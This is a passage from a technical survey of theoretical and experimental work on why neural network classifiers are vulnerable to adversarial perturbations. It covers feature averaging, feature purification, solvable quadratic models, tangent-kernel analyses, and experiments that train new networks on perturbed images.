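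In 2024, most of this was conjecture. Min and Vidal proved, only for training on the exact centres, that a positive neuron already close to the average of its class's centres moves closer to it if p = 1 and away from it if p is at least 3. They conjectured that gradient flow from a small random start reaches F for p = 1 and F⁽ᵖ⁾ for p from 3 up to some limit, because almost all responses and gradients vanish if p is too large. Their experiment with 2,000 neurons and ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported this. For p = 1, the neurons with large weights aligned only with the two class averages. For p = 3, each of the ten centres had at least one of these neurons aligned with it.

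Li and colleagues then proved the ReLU case in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other case for every p greater than 2. ("GMM" stands for Gaussian mixture model, the cluster data used here.) They also showed that the result is nearly the best possible, because every classifier fails on at least the smaller class's share of inputs at a radius of √2/2, and the trained network's radius approaches √2/2 as the noise shrinks.

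The proof uses the squared loss and equally many examples from each cluster. Its most restrictive condition is that every neuron must start clearly closer to one centre than to any other, or clearly away from them all. A random start does not satisfy this. In 1,000 dimensions, a random weight vector has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any centre, so the sampled noise helps determine which centre it approaches. In the paper's experiments, networks with random starts still reached the robust classifier.

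In another of their experiments, extra depth alone did not make a ReLU network robust. On 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks were both fragile, as were a tanh network and logistic regression. A polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible.

The evidence from real images is weaker. In 2024, Min and Vidal trained networks of 500 neurons to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The networks became more robust as p increased, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Increasing p also made networks more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, which has no hidden clusters of the kind the theory assumes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from suppressing weak responses, whichever directions the neurons learn.

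The cluster assumption fits the features of pretrained networks better. Min and Vidal used a network trained on ImageNet to extract features from the photographs in Caltech256, and found that the features of each class clustered together. They merged the 256 classes into ten arbitrary groups and trained a classifier on these features. Its accuracy and robustness both rose with p. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses similar structure to obtain robustness guarantees.

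### Labels for individual features

Training with more detailed labels can also separate the centres, without a new activation function. Li and colleagues label each example with its cluster instead of its class and train a ReLU network with k outputs, each with its own neurons. They then recover the original two-class decision by comparing the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative clusters.

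With cluster labels, training on an example from cluster q raises output q and lowers every other output, including those for other clusters of the same class. This pushes each neuron towards its own centre and away from the rest. With two-class labels, nothing in the loss separates two clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on cluster labels gives every neuron a weight vector close to a multiple of a single centre. The resulting two-class decision withstands perturbations of length √d/10 on almost all inputs. The exponentials in the probability formula suppress weak responses, as biases do in the constructed network.

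Li and colleagues construct another network whose neuron for cluster q has the weight vector μ_q plus the sum of all the centres in q's class. This network fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) make it misclassify inputs. The robustness therefore depends on gradient descent as well as on the labels.

They tested this on three kinds of data:

- On the synthetic clusters, training with two-class labels produced averages, and training with ten cluster labels produced neurons aligned with single centres.
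- On CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five. They took a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier) already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a two-layer network of 30 neurons. The mean features of each original class served as the centres, and the weights showed the same two patterns.
- They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd against even MNIST digits. Networks trained with ten labels kept more accuracy under attack than networks trained with two, for both l2 and l-infinity perturbations.

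The first of these tests is the clearest evidence that individual neurons learn averages of features, because it compares each of the ten weight vectors with the centres. In the CIFAR-10 test, Li and colleagues averaged the weight vectors in groups of three before measuring cosines, and in a further test on features from CLIP, a pretrained image-text model, they used groups of 100. The mean of 100 neurons that had each learned a different centre would also look much like feature averaging, so the CLIP test does not show whether individual neurons learn averages.

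The robustness tests may understate the benefit of cluster labels. To compare the networks fairly, Li and colleagues summed the ten-class network's outputs for each side instead of its probabilities, which removes the exponentials. On the synthetic data, an ideal network with one neuron per centre and no biases would then fail at a distance of about 23, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network and a best possible distance of about 39.

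### One feature plus a faint mixture

In the cluster data, an input contains one feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study inputs that combine many features at once:

x = Σⱼ zⱼ Mⱼ + noise.

The d features Mⱼ are perpendicular and have length 1. Only about S of the d coefficients zⱼ are nonzero in any input, and these are typically about 1/√S in size. This model, called sparse coding, is commonly used to describe images and sound. The label is the sign of Σⱼ vⱼ zⱼ, where the vⱼ are fixed numbers of similar size. In the main theorem, S is d^0.36, so with 10,000 dimensions an input contains about 28 features, each with a coefficient of about 0.19.

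Training starts from small random weights. By chance, some neurons start with a slightly larger component along one feature than is usual, and this component grows faster than the others. Each neuron also has a threshold, which Allen-Zhu and Li raise on a fixed schedule, so that it responds only when its own feature is clearly present. After training, many neurons have weight vectors that, up to constant factors, are proportional to

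vⱼMⱼ + (S/d) Σ_q≠ⱼ v_q M_q.

The first term is a pure feature, and the second is a faint mixture of all the other features, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

The mixture accumulates because each active example adds a multiple of yx to the weight vector, where y is the label. Apart from noise, the component of yx along the direction Σⱼ vⱼMⱼ is proportional to y Σⱼ vⱼzⱼ, which is never negative because y is the sign of that sum. So the mixture grows whichever examples activate the neuron. This happens even when the noise is so strong that projecting an input onto the mixture would be useless for classification, because a gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label locally.

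The mixture has little effect on a neuron's response to clean inputs. With d = 10,000, S = 28 and all constants set to 1, it contributes about 0.003 to the response, compared with 0.19 from the pure feature. It also accounts for only 7% of the squared length of the weight vector.

The input gradient is mostly mixture, even though each neuron is 93% pure. About 28 features are active at a given input. Their pure parts are perpendicular, so their sum has a length of only √28, or about 5.3. The 28 mixtures point in nearly the same direction, so they add up to a length of about 7.8 and make up almost 70% of the gradient's squared length. This is the same effect as in the earlier comparison of small shared shifts with large random vectors, except that here both parts come from the training data.

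Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a perturbation along the mixture direction changes the label of almost every input. The direction depends only on the features and the labelling rule, so the same perturbation (up to its sign) works across inputs and across networks trained from different random starts. Unlimited data, weight decay and very long training do not prevent this vulnerability. In an experiment on AlexNet, an early image classifier, the mixture accumulated even when training started from pure features.

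The proved loss of robustness is modest, however. In the example above, the trained network fails at a distance of about 0.11, and without the mixtures it would fail at about 0.19. A linear classifier fails at 0.01. Removing the mixtures makes a larger difference when more features are present at once. With S = 100, the same arithmetic gives 0.01 for the trained network and 0.1 without the mixtures.

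### What adversarial training changes

In the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li, let u be the mixture direction, rescaled to length 1. Adversarial training replaces an example x with x − yτu, where τ is the length of the perturbation. The update then uses

y(x − yτu) = yx − τu,

since y² = 1. Every perturbed example therefore subtracts the same multiple of u, whatever its label. With d = 10,000, a clean example adds only about 0.01 along u, while a perturbation of length 0.19 takes away 0.19. The mixture shrinks quickly, and the large pure parts of the weight vectors hardly change.

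Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. They prove that adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack, starting from an ordinarily trained network, removes nearly all errors against every perturbation up to a radius slightly below 1/√S. The total change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their length. They also prove that, for some data of this kind, no lazily trained version of the network does much better than chance under small l-infinity attacks, so the features must change to achieve this robustness.

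On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 given ordinary training had more than 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, its accuracy was above 65% on clean images and above 42% under attack. The weight vectors stayed strongly aligned with those from ordinary training, although neither set resembled the random initial weights. This is consistent with purification, but adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights, which also makes high alignment more likely.

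Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, reach a different conclusion about what adversarial training does. Their inputs consist of many patches, as in an image. Each class has a strong feature that appears in a few patches and a weak feature that appears in most of the other patches. For an elephant, the strong feature might be the trunk and the weak feature the skin texture.

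In this analysis, gradient descent trains a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is cubic for small responses. Early in training, a feature's component in a weight vector therefore grows in proportion to the cube of the feature's strength, summed over patches. For example, a strong feature with strength 5 that appears in one patch gives a sum of 125, while a weak feature with strength 1 that appears in 1,000 patches gives a sum of 1,000, so the network learns mostly the weak feature. An attacker can then replace the weak feature in each patch with that of another class while changing each coordinate by at most about 1.

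In this model, ordinary training largely neglects the strong feature, so cleaning up the existing weights would not be enough. Li and Li prove that adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong ones. They report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, hold that ordinary training already finds most of each robust feature.

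In the patch model, which features count as robust depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. Li and Li use an l-infinity limit, under which removing the weak feature takes a smaller perturbation than removing the strong one. In Euclidean (l2) length, removing the weak feature from 1,000 patches takes a perturbation of about 32, while removing the strong feature from its single patch takes 5. Their result is therefore hard to compare directly with the l2 results on clusters.

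Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on their synthetic clusters, using networks with 100 neurons. It pushed each neuron towards a single cluster centre, but training with cluster labels did this more completely and made the networks slightly more robust. Adversarial training worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to half the distance between two centres.

### Average or residue

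| | Features in one input | Start of training | What a neuron holds after ordinary training | Perturbation that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One centre | Very small random weights | Average of its class's centres | Signed sum of all centres |
| Min and Vidal, p > 2 | One centre | Very small weights, each neuron clearly closest to one centre or away from all | A single centre | From one centre towards one of the other class |
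| Allen-Zhu and Li | About S of d features | Small random weights, with thresholds raised on a schedule | One feature plus a faint mixture | Signed sum of all features |
| Li and Li | A strong feature in few patches, a weak one in many | Random weights of ordinary size | Mostly the weak feature | From one class's weak feature to another's |

Feature averaging and the dense mixture both make the network vulnerable to perturbations along a signed sum of features, but they arise under different conditions. Averaging requires neurons that are active on their whole class, since each neuron then learns equally from all of the class's clusters. Thresholds and the polynomial ReLU make neurons more selective. In the cluster data, a selective neuron responds almost only to its own cluster, so it learns nearly that cluster's centre alone instead of an average. In the sparse-coding data, every input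 that contains the neuron's feature also contains many others, so even a selective neuron still picks up a little of each.

The two cases also differ in the weights. With ten clusters, an averaging neuron has a cosine of about 0.45 with each of its class's five centres. In the sparse-coding example, a neuron has a cosine of 0.96 with one feature and about 0.003 with each of the rest. The typical cosine between random directions in 10,000 dimensions is 0.01, which is larger than 0.003, so comparing single weight vectors with single features would miss the mixture. The mixture is visible only in the neuron's projection onto the whole signed sum, or in the input gradient, where the contributions of many neurons add up.

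## Solvable models: when the perturbation follows the target function itself

In the cluster and sparse-coding data, robust classifiers exist, but ordinary training fails to find them. A network can also be sensitive to perturbations because the target function is itself sensitive. In some simple models, one can calculate exactly what the trained network computes, which helps to separate these two causes.

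### A quadratic target

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compared how accurately different kinds of training learn a quadratic function. Dohmatob and Bietti use the same model to study sensitivity. The d input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the network has to predict the number

f*(x) = x′Bx + b₀,

where x′ is the transpose of x, B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and b₀ makes the average target zero. The network has a quadratic activation, output weights fixed at 1 and an adjustable constant c, so its output is also quadratic:

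f(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² + c = x′Mx + c, with M = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼ′.

Each neuron gradient is 2(wⱼ·x)wⱼ, and their sum is g(x) = 2Mx.

Training data are unlimited, and every step uses a new example. With the best choice of c, the mean squared error is 2‖M − B‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A network of m neurons can only produce a matrix M of rank at most m, and Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent finds the best such matrix. If m is at least the rank of B, M tends to B and the network's input gradient tends to 2Bx, which is the target's gradient. The steepest-ascent perturbation of the network is then the target's direction of steepest ascent.

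For example, let B have 3 and 1 as its first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else, and let x = (1, 1, 5, …). The gradient is then (6, 2, 0, …), which is proportional to (3, 1, 0, …). The large third coordinate of x does not affect the gradient because the target does not depend on it.

The starting weights do not affect this gradient, only how M is split between the neurons. For example, two neurons with weight vectors (√3, 0, …) and (0, 1, …) give the matrix B, but so do two with (√1.5, √0.5, …) and (√1.5, −√0.5, …), each of which mixes the two directions.

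A step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises both the network's output and the true value by 0.66, so the prediction is still correct for the new input. It is wrong only if the correct answer is supposed to stay the same, as when someone alters an image without changing what it shows.

### Error and sensitivity

Dohmatob and Bietti measure sensitivity by the mean squared length of the input gradient, E‖g(x)‖². For small e, multiplying this by e² gives the mean squared change in the output under the worst perturbation of length e. The normalised sensitivity is the network's sensitivity divided by the target's, which is 4‖B‖². The normalised error is the network's mean squared error divided by the target's variance, which is 2‖B‖².

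If the network is too narrow, it learns only the m largest eigenvalues of B. With the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in decreasing order, the results are

normalised sensitivity = (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)/‖B‖²,

normalised error = (λₘ₊₁² + … + λ_d²)/‖B‖².

The sensitivity and the error sum to 1. In the example, a single neuron learns the eigenvalue 3 and misses the eigenvalue 1, so the sensitivity is 0.9 and the error is 0.1.

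Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The tradeoff is rather weak, since the narrow network is more stable only because it ignores part of the target. A constant output would be perfectly stable but have an error of 1. The sum also follows from Pythagoras' theorem for any family of matrices that contains every positive multiple of its members. If M is the best fit to B in such a family, rescaling M cannot improve the fit, so M is perpendicular to B − M and ‖M‖² + ‖B − M‖² = ‖B‖².

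For the same model, Dohmatob and Bietti show that the best universal perturbation, the fixed direction with the largest mean squared effect on the output, is the leading eigenvector of the average of g(x)g(x)′, which equals 4B². In the example, this direction is the first coordinate axis, which accounts for 36 of the total sensitivity of 40. A step along it raises or lowers the output depending on the sign of x₁.

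### Training only one layer, or training lazily

The random features model trains only the output weights, while the neural tangent model replaces the network with its linear approximation in the hidden weights. Chizat and colleagues show that these models correspond to the two layers' separate contributions to lazy training.

With random features, the gradient can follow the random weights' distribution instead of the target. Suppose that the hidden weight vectors have covariance matrix Γ and that the width grows in proportion to d. For the quadratic activation, the best output weights are then nearly equal, so M is nearly a multiple of Σⱼ wⱼwⱼ′. With many neurons per input dimension, this sum is close to a multiple of Γ. The network therefore learns the multiple of Γ closest to B, and its gradient points along Γx. The normalised sensitivity tends to α² and the normalised error to 1 − α²,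 where

α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖ ‖Γ‖)

is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

If the random weights favour no direction, Γ is a multiple of the identity and the gradient points along x. If Γ is proportional to B, the gradient is 2Bx, but only because the random weights were chosen to suit the target. Dohmatob and Bietti's simulations of both cases, with 450 input dimensions, matched their formulas. The limit on width matters because about 101,000 random neurons could represent any quadratic function of 450 coordinates.

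The neural tangent model can represent every symmetric matrix once m reaches d, so its gradient then also tends to 2Bx. A gradient along the target's directions therefore does not prove feature learning. Full training needs fewer neurons than the tangent model. It needs two for the example above, whereas the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues gives the tangent model a normalised error of 0.81 even with 45 neurons in 450 dimensions.

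The table applies these results to the example, with 450 dimensions and random weights that favour no direction. The tangent model in the table omits the function the network computes before training.

| Network | Direction of the gradient at x = (1, 1, 5, …) | Normalised error | Normalised sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Random | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Random features, many neurons per dimension | (1, 1, 5, …) | 0.996 | 0.004 |
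| Neural tangent, at least 450 neurons | (3, 1, 0, …) | 0 | 1 |
| Fully trained, one neuron | (1, 0, 0, …) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fully trained, two or more neurons | (3, 1, 0, …) | 0 | 1 |

Full training makes this network ten times as sensitive, but it also multiplies the variance of the output by ten. For any quadratic function with mean zero on these inputs, the mean squared gradient is twice the variance. So training can change the gradient's direction in this model, but not the sensitivity relative to the output variance.

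### What the starting function adds

A real network does not begin at zero. Let f₀ be the function it computes before training, with random output weights of variance 1/m and hidden weight vectors of length about 1. Its mean squared gradient is about 4, so its normalised sensitivity is about 1/‖B‖². Dohmatob and Bietti give these formulas for a tangent model that includes f₀:

error with f₀ = error without f₀,

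sensitivity with f₀ = sensitivity without f₀ + about 1/‖B‖².

The simulations used 450 dimensions, 10 to 1,500 neurons and a million examples to approximate unlimited data. When the target was weak relative to the starting weights, these weights substantially increased the measured sensitivity but did not change the error.

When m is at least d, the second formula matches the sensitivity of the correction that training adds, f* − f₀, rather than that of the complete network. The mean squared gradients of f* and f₀ add up in this correction because f₀ has random signs. In the complete network, the correction cancels f₀, so the error is zero and the network has the same gradient as the target.

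The start does survive if training stops early. Dohmatob and Bietti analyse this for the random features model, using a penalty of strength λ on changes to the output weights as a substitute for stopping at a time proportional to 1/λ. With the quadratic activation, nearly all of the random starting output is multiplied by λ/(λ + 2). It adds about

(λ/(λ + 2))²/‖B‖²

to both the error and the sensitivity. When λ = 2, this is a quarter of the untrained network's sensitivity, and it vanishes as λ tends to zero.

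This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which the starting weights dominate the gradient after lazy training, because the weights move much further here. With 450 dimensions and 1,500 neurons, a rough calculation suggests that cancelling f₀ requires shifting each weight vector by about a third of its length. Wang and colleagues' limit on this shift, with its constant set to 1, is about 0.1%, far too little to remove the random gradient.

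Many lazy models remove the starting function f₀, either by subtracting it from the output or by starting with pairs of neurons that have identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that they cancel at every input. Both methods also remove the random gradient of f₀, so results for these models may not apply to networks that keep it.

### Perturbations from the tangent kernel

Without the starting function, one can calculate a lazily trained network's perturbation before training it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, do this with the tangent kernel Θ(x, x̃), the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs. For an infinitely wide network trained to the end on the squared loss, the average output over random starts is

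f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ),

where the coefficients cᵢ make f fit every training label. Its input gradient is Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ), which depends only on the architecture and the training data.

Tsilivis and Kempe compared this gradient with the gradients of wide two-layer networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. The two stayed closely aligned throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, eventually to zero. But they often subtracted the starting function before making such comparisons, so the close match is weaker evidence about networks that keep it.

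They also split the prediction f into one function, which they call a feature, for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix on the training data. The features add up to f, and their gradients add up to g. Each feature is a function of the whole input, so its gradient can point in different directions at different inputs. They measured each feature's accuracy on held-out images, with and without a one-step attack.

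The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. They were also similar across seven architectures, and some were easy to interpret. One seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but failed under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. Gradient descent fits components with large eigenvalues first, which suggests that networks learn robust features early and fragile but useful ones later.

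Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust. Adversarial training of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 rotated the kernel faster early on than ordinary training did, and made its 20 largest eigenvalues more dominant.

### When ordinary features are enough

Under some conditions, the directions that ordinary training learns are also the best ones for robustness. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study targets whose average value depends on the input only through its projections onto a few directions. They measure the robust error by

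E[max (f(x + δ) − y)²], over all perturbations δ of length at most e.

Here y is the original target, so any output change that increases the error counts against the network, even if the perturbation also changes the true function's value.

Suppose that the target and the projections onto its directions are independent of the rest of the input. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a predictor can then achieve the lowest possible robust error using these projections alone. Their proof starts with any predictor f and averages it over the irrelevant part of the input, which gives a new predictor h:

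1. Restrict the attacker of f to perturbations along the target's directions. This cannot increase the robust error of f.
2. For any such perturbation, independence implies that f equals h on average over the irrelevant part. The mean squared error of f is therefore that of h plus the variance of f around h.
3. The attacker of h gains nothing from the other directions, because h ignores them. The robust error of h is therefore no larger than that of f.

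For example, suppose the target is x₁, all coordinates are standard normal, and e = 1. The predictor x₁ + 0.5x₂ has a robust error of about 2.39, compared with 1 for x₁ alone. The best linear predictor is 0.5x₁, which has the same direction as the target but a smaller slope, and its robust error is about 0.90.

This suggests a two-stage method. Ordinary training of the hidden layer finds the target's directions, and adversarial training then adjusts only the output weights. The number of extra examples needed for the second stage does not depend on d. If the target is a fixed polynomial of a single projection of Gaussian inputs, existing algorithms can find the direction with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the polynomial depends on several directions, one existing guarantee requires roughly d² examples and a polynomial that curves in all of them. Its algorithm starts with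 paired neurons whose outputs cancel, then takes one large gradient step with weight decay that exactly cancels the starting weights.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the approach on networks of 100 neurons with 100 input dimensions and e = 1. The target was a ReLU, a tanh or a quadratic function of one projection. Adversarial training of both layers from random weights gave a considerably higher robust error than adversarial training that started with every hidden weight vector along the true direction. Starting from a hidden layer trained in the standard way also reduced the error considerably, though that layer had recovered the direction imperfectly. They conclude that adversarial training of the first layer may be suboptimal here, even with a constant supply of new examples. The experiments used only small networks and averaged three runs, and they don't show which directions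 the networks learned when both layers were trained adversarially from random weights.

The theorem depends heavily on the input coordinates being independent. With correlated Gaussian inputs and a linear target u·x, the best robust linear predictor points along u only if u is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Otherwise it tilts towards directions in which the inputs vary more. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so this exception probably matters in practice.

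Cluster data also violate the assumption. The projection onto the signed sum of centres is enough for accuracy, but the robust classifier also uses the rest of the input to identify which cluster an example came from. Applying the theorem by projecting these data onto the directions that determine the label would therefore produce a fragile classifier.

### Limited data and ignored directions

With limited data, a network may miss some of the target's directions and fit noise in others. Rocks and Mehta (2021) analyse this in *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* for least-squares regression with and without a layer of random features. They write the linear part of the target as β·x and the corresponding part of the prediction as β·(Px), where the matrix P depends on the training inputs and the random features. The rest of the prediction comes from noise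 and nonlinearity.

Any perturbation then splits into an effective part, to which P responds, and an ineffective part, which P maps to zero. Rocks and Mehta applied 200 random perturbations of each kind to the same input. Changes in the prediction correlated with changes in the true value for the effective perturbations but not for the ineffective ones. They call the effective directions "adversarial", a broader use of the word than usual because it includes every direction in which the model responds systematically.

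The simplest case is linear regression without a hidden layer. Without noise, the model's input gradient is Pβ, where β is the target's coefficient vector and P projects onto the span of the training inputs. With 500 Gaussian examples in 1,000 dimensions, Pβ has about half of β's squared length and a cosine of about 0.71 with β. The steepest direction still comes from the target, but it lacks the part of β outside the span.

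Label noise adds another vector within the span. Suppose that β has length 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. With 900 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the noise contributes about 0.91 to the gradient's squared length and the target contributes 0.9, so about half of the squared length comes from fitted noise. With 10,000 examples, the noise contributes about 1%. With unlimited data, the noise contributes nothing and the training examples cover every direction. The results of Dohmatob and Bietti therefore exclude a source of fragility that comes from the data but does not help predict new labels.

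### What Gaussian inputs leave out

Gaussian inputs also rule out models that are both accurate and robust. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the mean squared gradient of any smooth function of independent standard normal inputs is at least the function's variance. A function with variance 1 therefore has a root-mean-square gradient of at least 1, while a typical input has length √d. Any accurate model of such a function is sensitive to perturbations of relative size 1/√d, the same order as for random networks.

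With unlimited Gaussian data, only one continuous function has zero error, whereas well-separated clusters allow both fragile and robust solutions that are equally accurate. The quadratic model is good evidence that a perturbation can follow the target itself, but it cannot show whether gradient descent tends to find fragile solutions when equally accurate robust ones exist.

Researchers still dispute which kind of data more closely resembles real images. Dohmatob and Bietti mention measurements in which different classes of natural images were well separated, which would allow classifiers to be both accurate and robust. But they suspect that limited sampling makes the classes look more separate than they are, and point out that some cats look like dogs. Such cases limit robustness near the ambiguous images, but they do not explain why a network should be fragile at a typical image of a cat,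 unless most such images are also close to images of dogs.

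## Experiments that train new networks on perturbations

In a solvable model, the target function specifies which directions carry information about the label, so one can compare a perturbation with them directly. Photographs have no such specification, so experimenters can test perturbations indirectly by training a new network on perturbed images and seeing what it learns. They perturb each training image until a trained network assigns it a chosen class, usually a wrong one, and then relabel the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might gain a faint pattern that makes the original network output "cat", and the new label "cat". If the pattern contains feature directions for cats, a new network trained only on such images should recognise cats in unperturbed photographs, even though its training labels look wrong to a person.

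### The original experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran this test on deep image classifiers. They call any function of the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse that correlation. Their procedure had four steps:

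1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. They picked a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always maps one class to the same other class.
3. They perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it the target class, and relabelled it with that class.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on the original test set.

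On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new classifier reached 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in a few broad classes, it reached 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

The fixed rule makes the test harder. When targets are random, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its new label, so ignoring it does the new network little harm. Under the fixed rule, every image of a dog might be labeled "cat", and a network that learned this association would misclassify every clean dog. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the new network often relied on the perturbations even though the visible content predicted the training labels perfectly.

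Ilyas and colleagues also used the test to explain why perturbations transfer. They trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

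### Leakage, model errors and bugs

In a comment on the experiment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may contain a weak version of an ordinary, robust cat feature. This leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. It is less likely to explain the fixed-rule results, because the robust features in those images point mainly to the wrong class.

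Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from a model's errors. A network trained on unmodified images that were all mislabelled also generalised to the original test set. A model's mistakes contain information about the model, so a new network can learn to imitate it by training on them. The perturbations still matter in the original experiment, because when the target labels are random, only the perturbation connects an image to its new label. But on Wallace's account, success mainly shows that the new network has recovered part of what the original network computes.

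In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that neither transfer between networks nor help train a new one, which shows that some perturbations are specific to a single network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*, since they claim only that non-robust features are one source of fragility. They also count the result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also useless for training.

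### Nearly perpendicular training inputs

Two-layer networks make it possible to calculate what the new network learns. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for networks without biases and with fixed output weights. The activation is a leaky ReLU, s(z) = max(z, γz), where γ is between 0 and 1, so an inactive neuron still responds weakly. Gradient flow trains the hidden layer for an unlimited time on n nearly perpendicular inputs. By an existing theorem, the trained network then has the same sign everywhere as the linear function

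F(z) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ·z.

If the inputs have equal lengths, the positive coefficients λᵢ differ by a factor of at most 3/γ².

The attack is aimed at this linear boundary. To move example i towards a target label tᵢ, it adds e tᵢ u to the example, where e is the perturbation's length and u is the vector Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum is a weighted version of the signed sum of training inputs from the theorems about the end of training.

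The new network trains on the inputs xᵢ + e tᵢ u with labels tᵢ. If these inputs are also nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies with new coefficients λ′ᵢ, and the new network has the sign of

Σᵢ λ′ᵢ tᵢ (xᵢ + e tᵢ u)·z = Σᵢ λ′ᵢ tᵢ xᵢ·z + e (Σᵢ λ′ᵢ) u·z,

since tᵢ² = 1. The sum over tᵢ xᵢ·z comes from the mislabelled images, and random target labels make its terms partly cancel. The term with u·z comes from the perturbations. Its parts all add up, and it always has the sign of the original network's prediction.

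One example has 400 perpendicular training inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with equal coefficients and e = 5. For a new input of length 100 along u, which correlates weakly with every training input, the perturbations contribute 500 and the mislabelled images typically about 25 (after division by Σᵢ λ′ᵢ), so the new network agrees with the original one. If the input is one of the training images, both contributions are 25, and they cancel when the target label was wrong. The theorem therefore excludes inputs that correlate strongly with a few training images and hardly at all with the rest, but test images are rarely that similar to a training image.

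The main weakness is that the result covers only small perturbations. Because they all lie along u, the perturbations make the inputs less perpendicular to one another. Kumano and colleagues note that this limits their length e to order √(d/n), which is 5 in the example, while realistic perturbations can be of order √d. The theorem's constants are much stricter, allowing a length of only about 0.04 here even with exactly perpendicular inputs and the most favourable γ. At that length the mislabelled images would outweigh the perturbations, so the proved agreement applies only to far larger n and d.

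In a variant of the test, the perturbations are added to random noise instead of training images, so the new network is trained on no natural data. The theorem is stronger for this variant. If d exceeds the square of the number of noise inputs, and there are at least as many noise inputs as original training inputs, the two networks agree on any given input with probability 99.99% when all these numbers are large.

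In one experiment with two-layer networks in 10,000 dimensions, the original network was trained on random vectors with random labels. A new network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise inputs correctly classified 99% of the original network's training data, compared with 65% after training on only 100 perturbed inputs and 50% after training on 10,000 unperturbed ones. The original data had no feature direction for the perturbations to encode, so they encoded the labels that the original network had memorised.

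Kumano and colleagues also repeated the test with deep networks on images. The table gives the new network's percentage accuracy on clean test images. The fixed rule assigned each image the next class in the list.

| Perturbation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, random targets | 92.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 |
| l2, fixed rule | 38.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| l-infinity, random targets | 89.1 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
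| l-infinity, fixed rule | 10.3 | 22.9 | 51.5 |
| A few pixels, random targets | 28.4 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
| A few pixels, fixed rule | 0.7 | 1.3 | 16.8 |
| l2, on random noise | 27.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on all three data sets. The 0.7% on MNIST is far worse than guessing because the new network learned to match the visible digits to their wrong labels. A network may fail this test because the visible content was easier to learn than the perturbations, so a failure does not prove that the perturbations lack useful information.

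### Wide networks and arbitrary data

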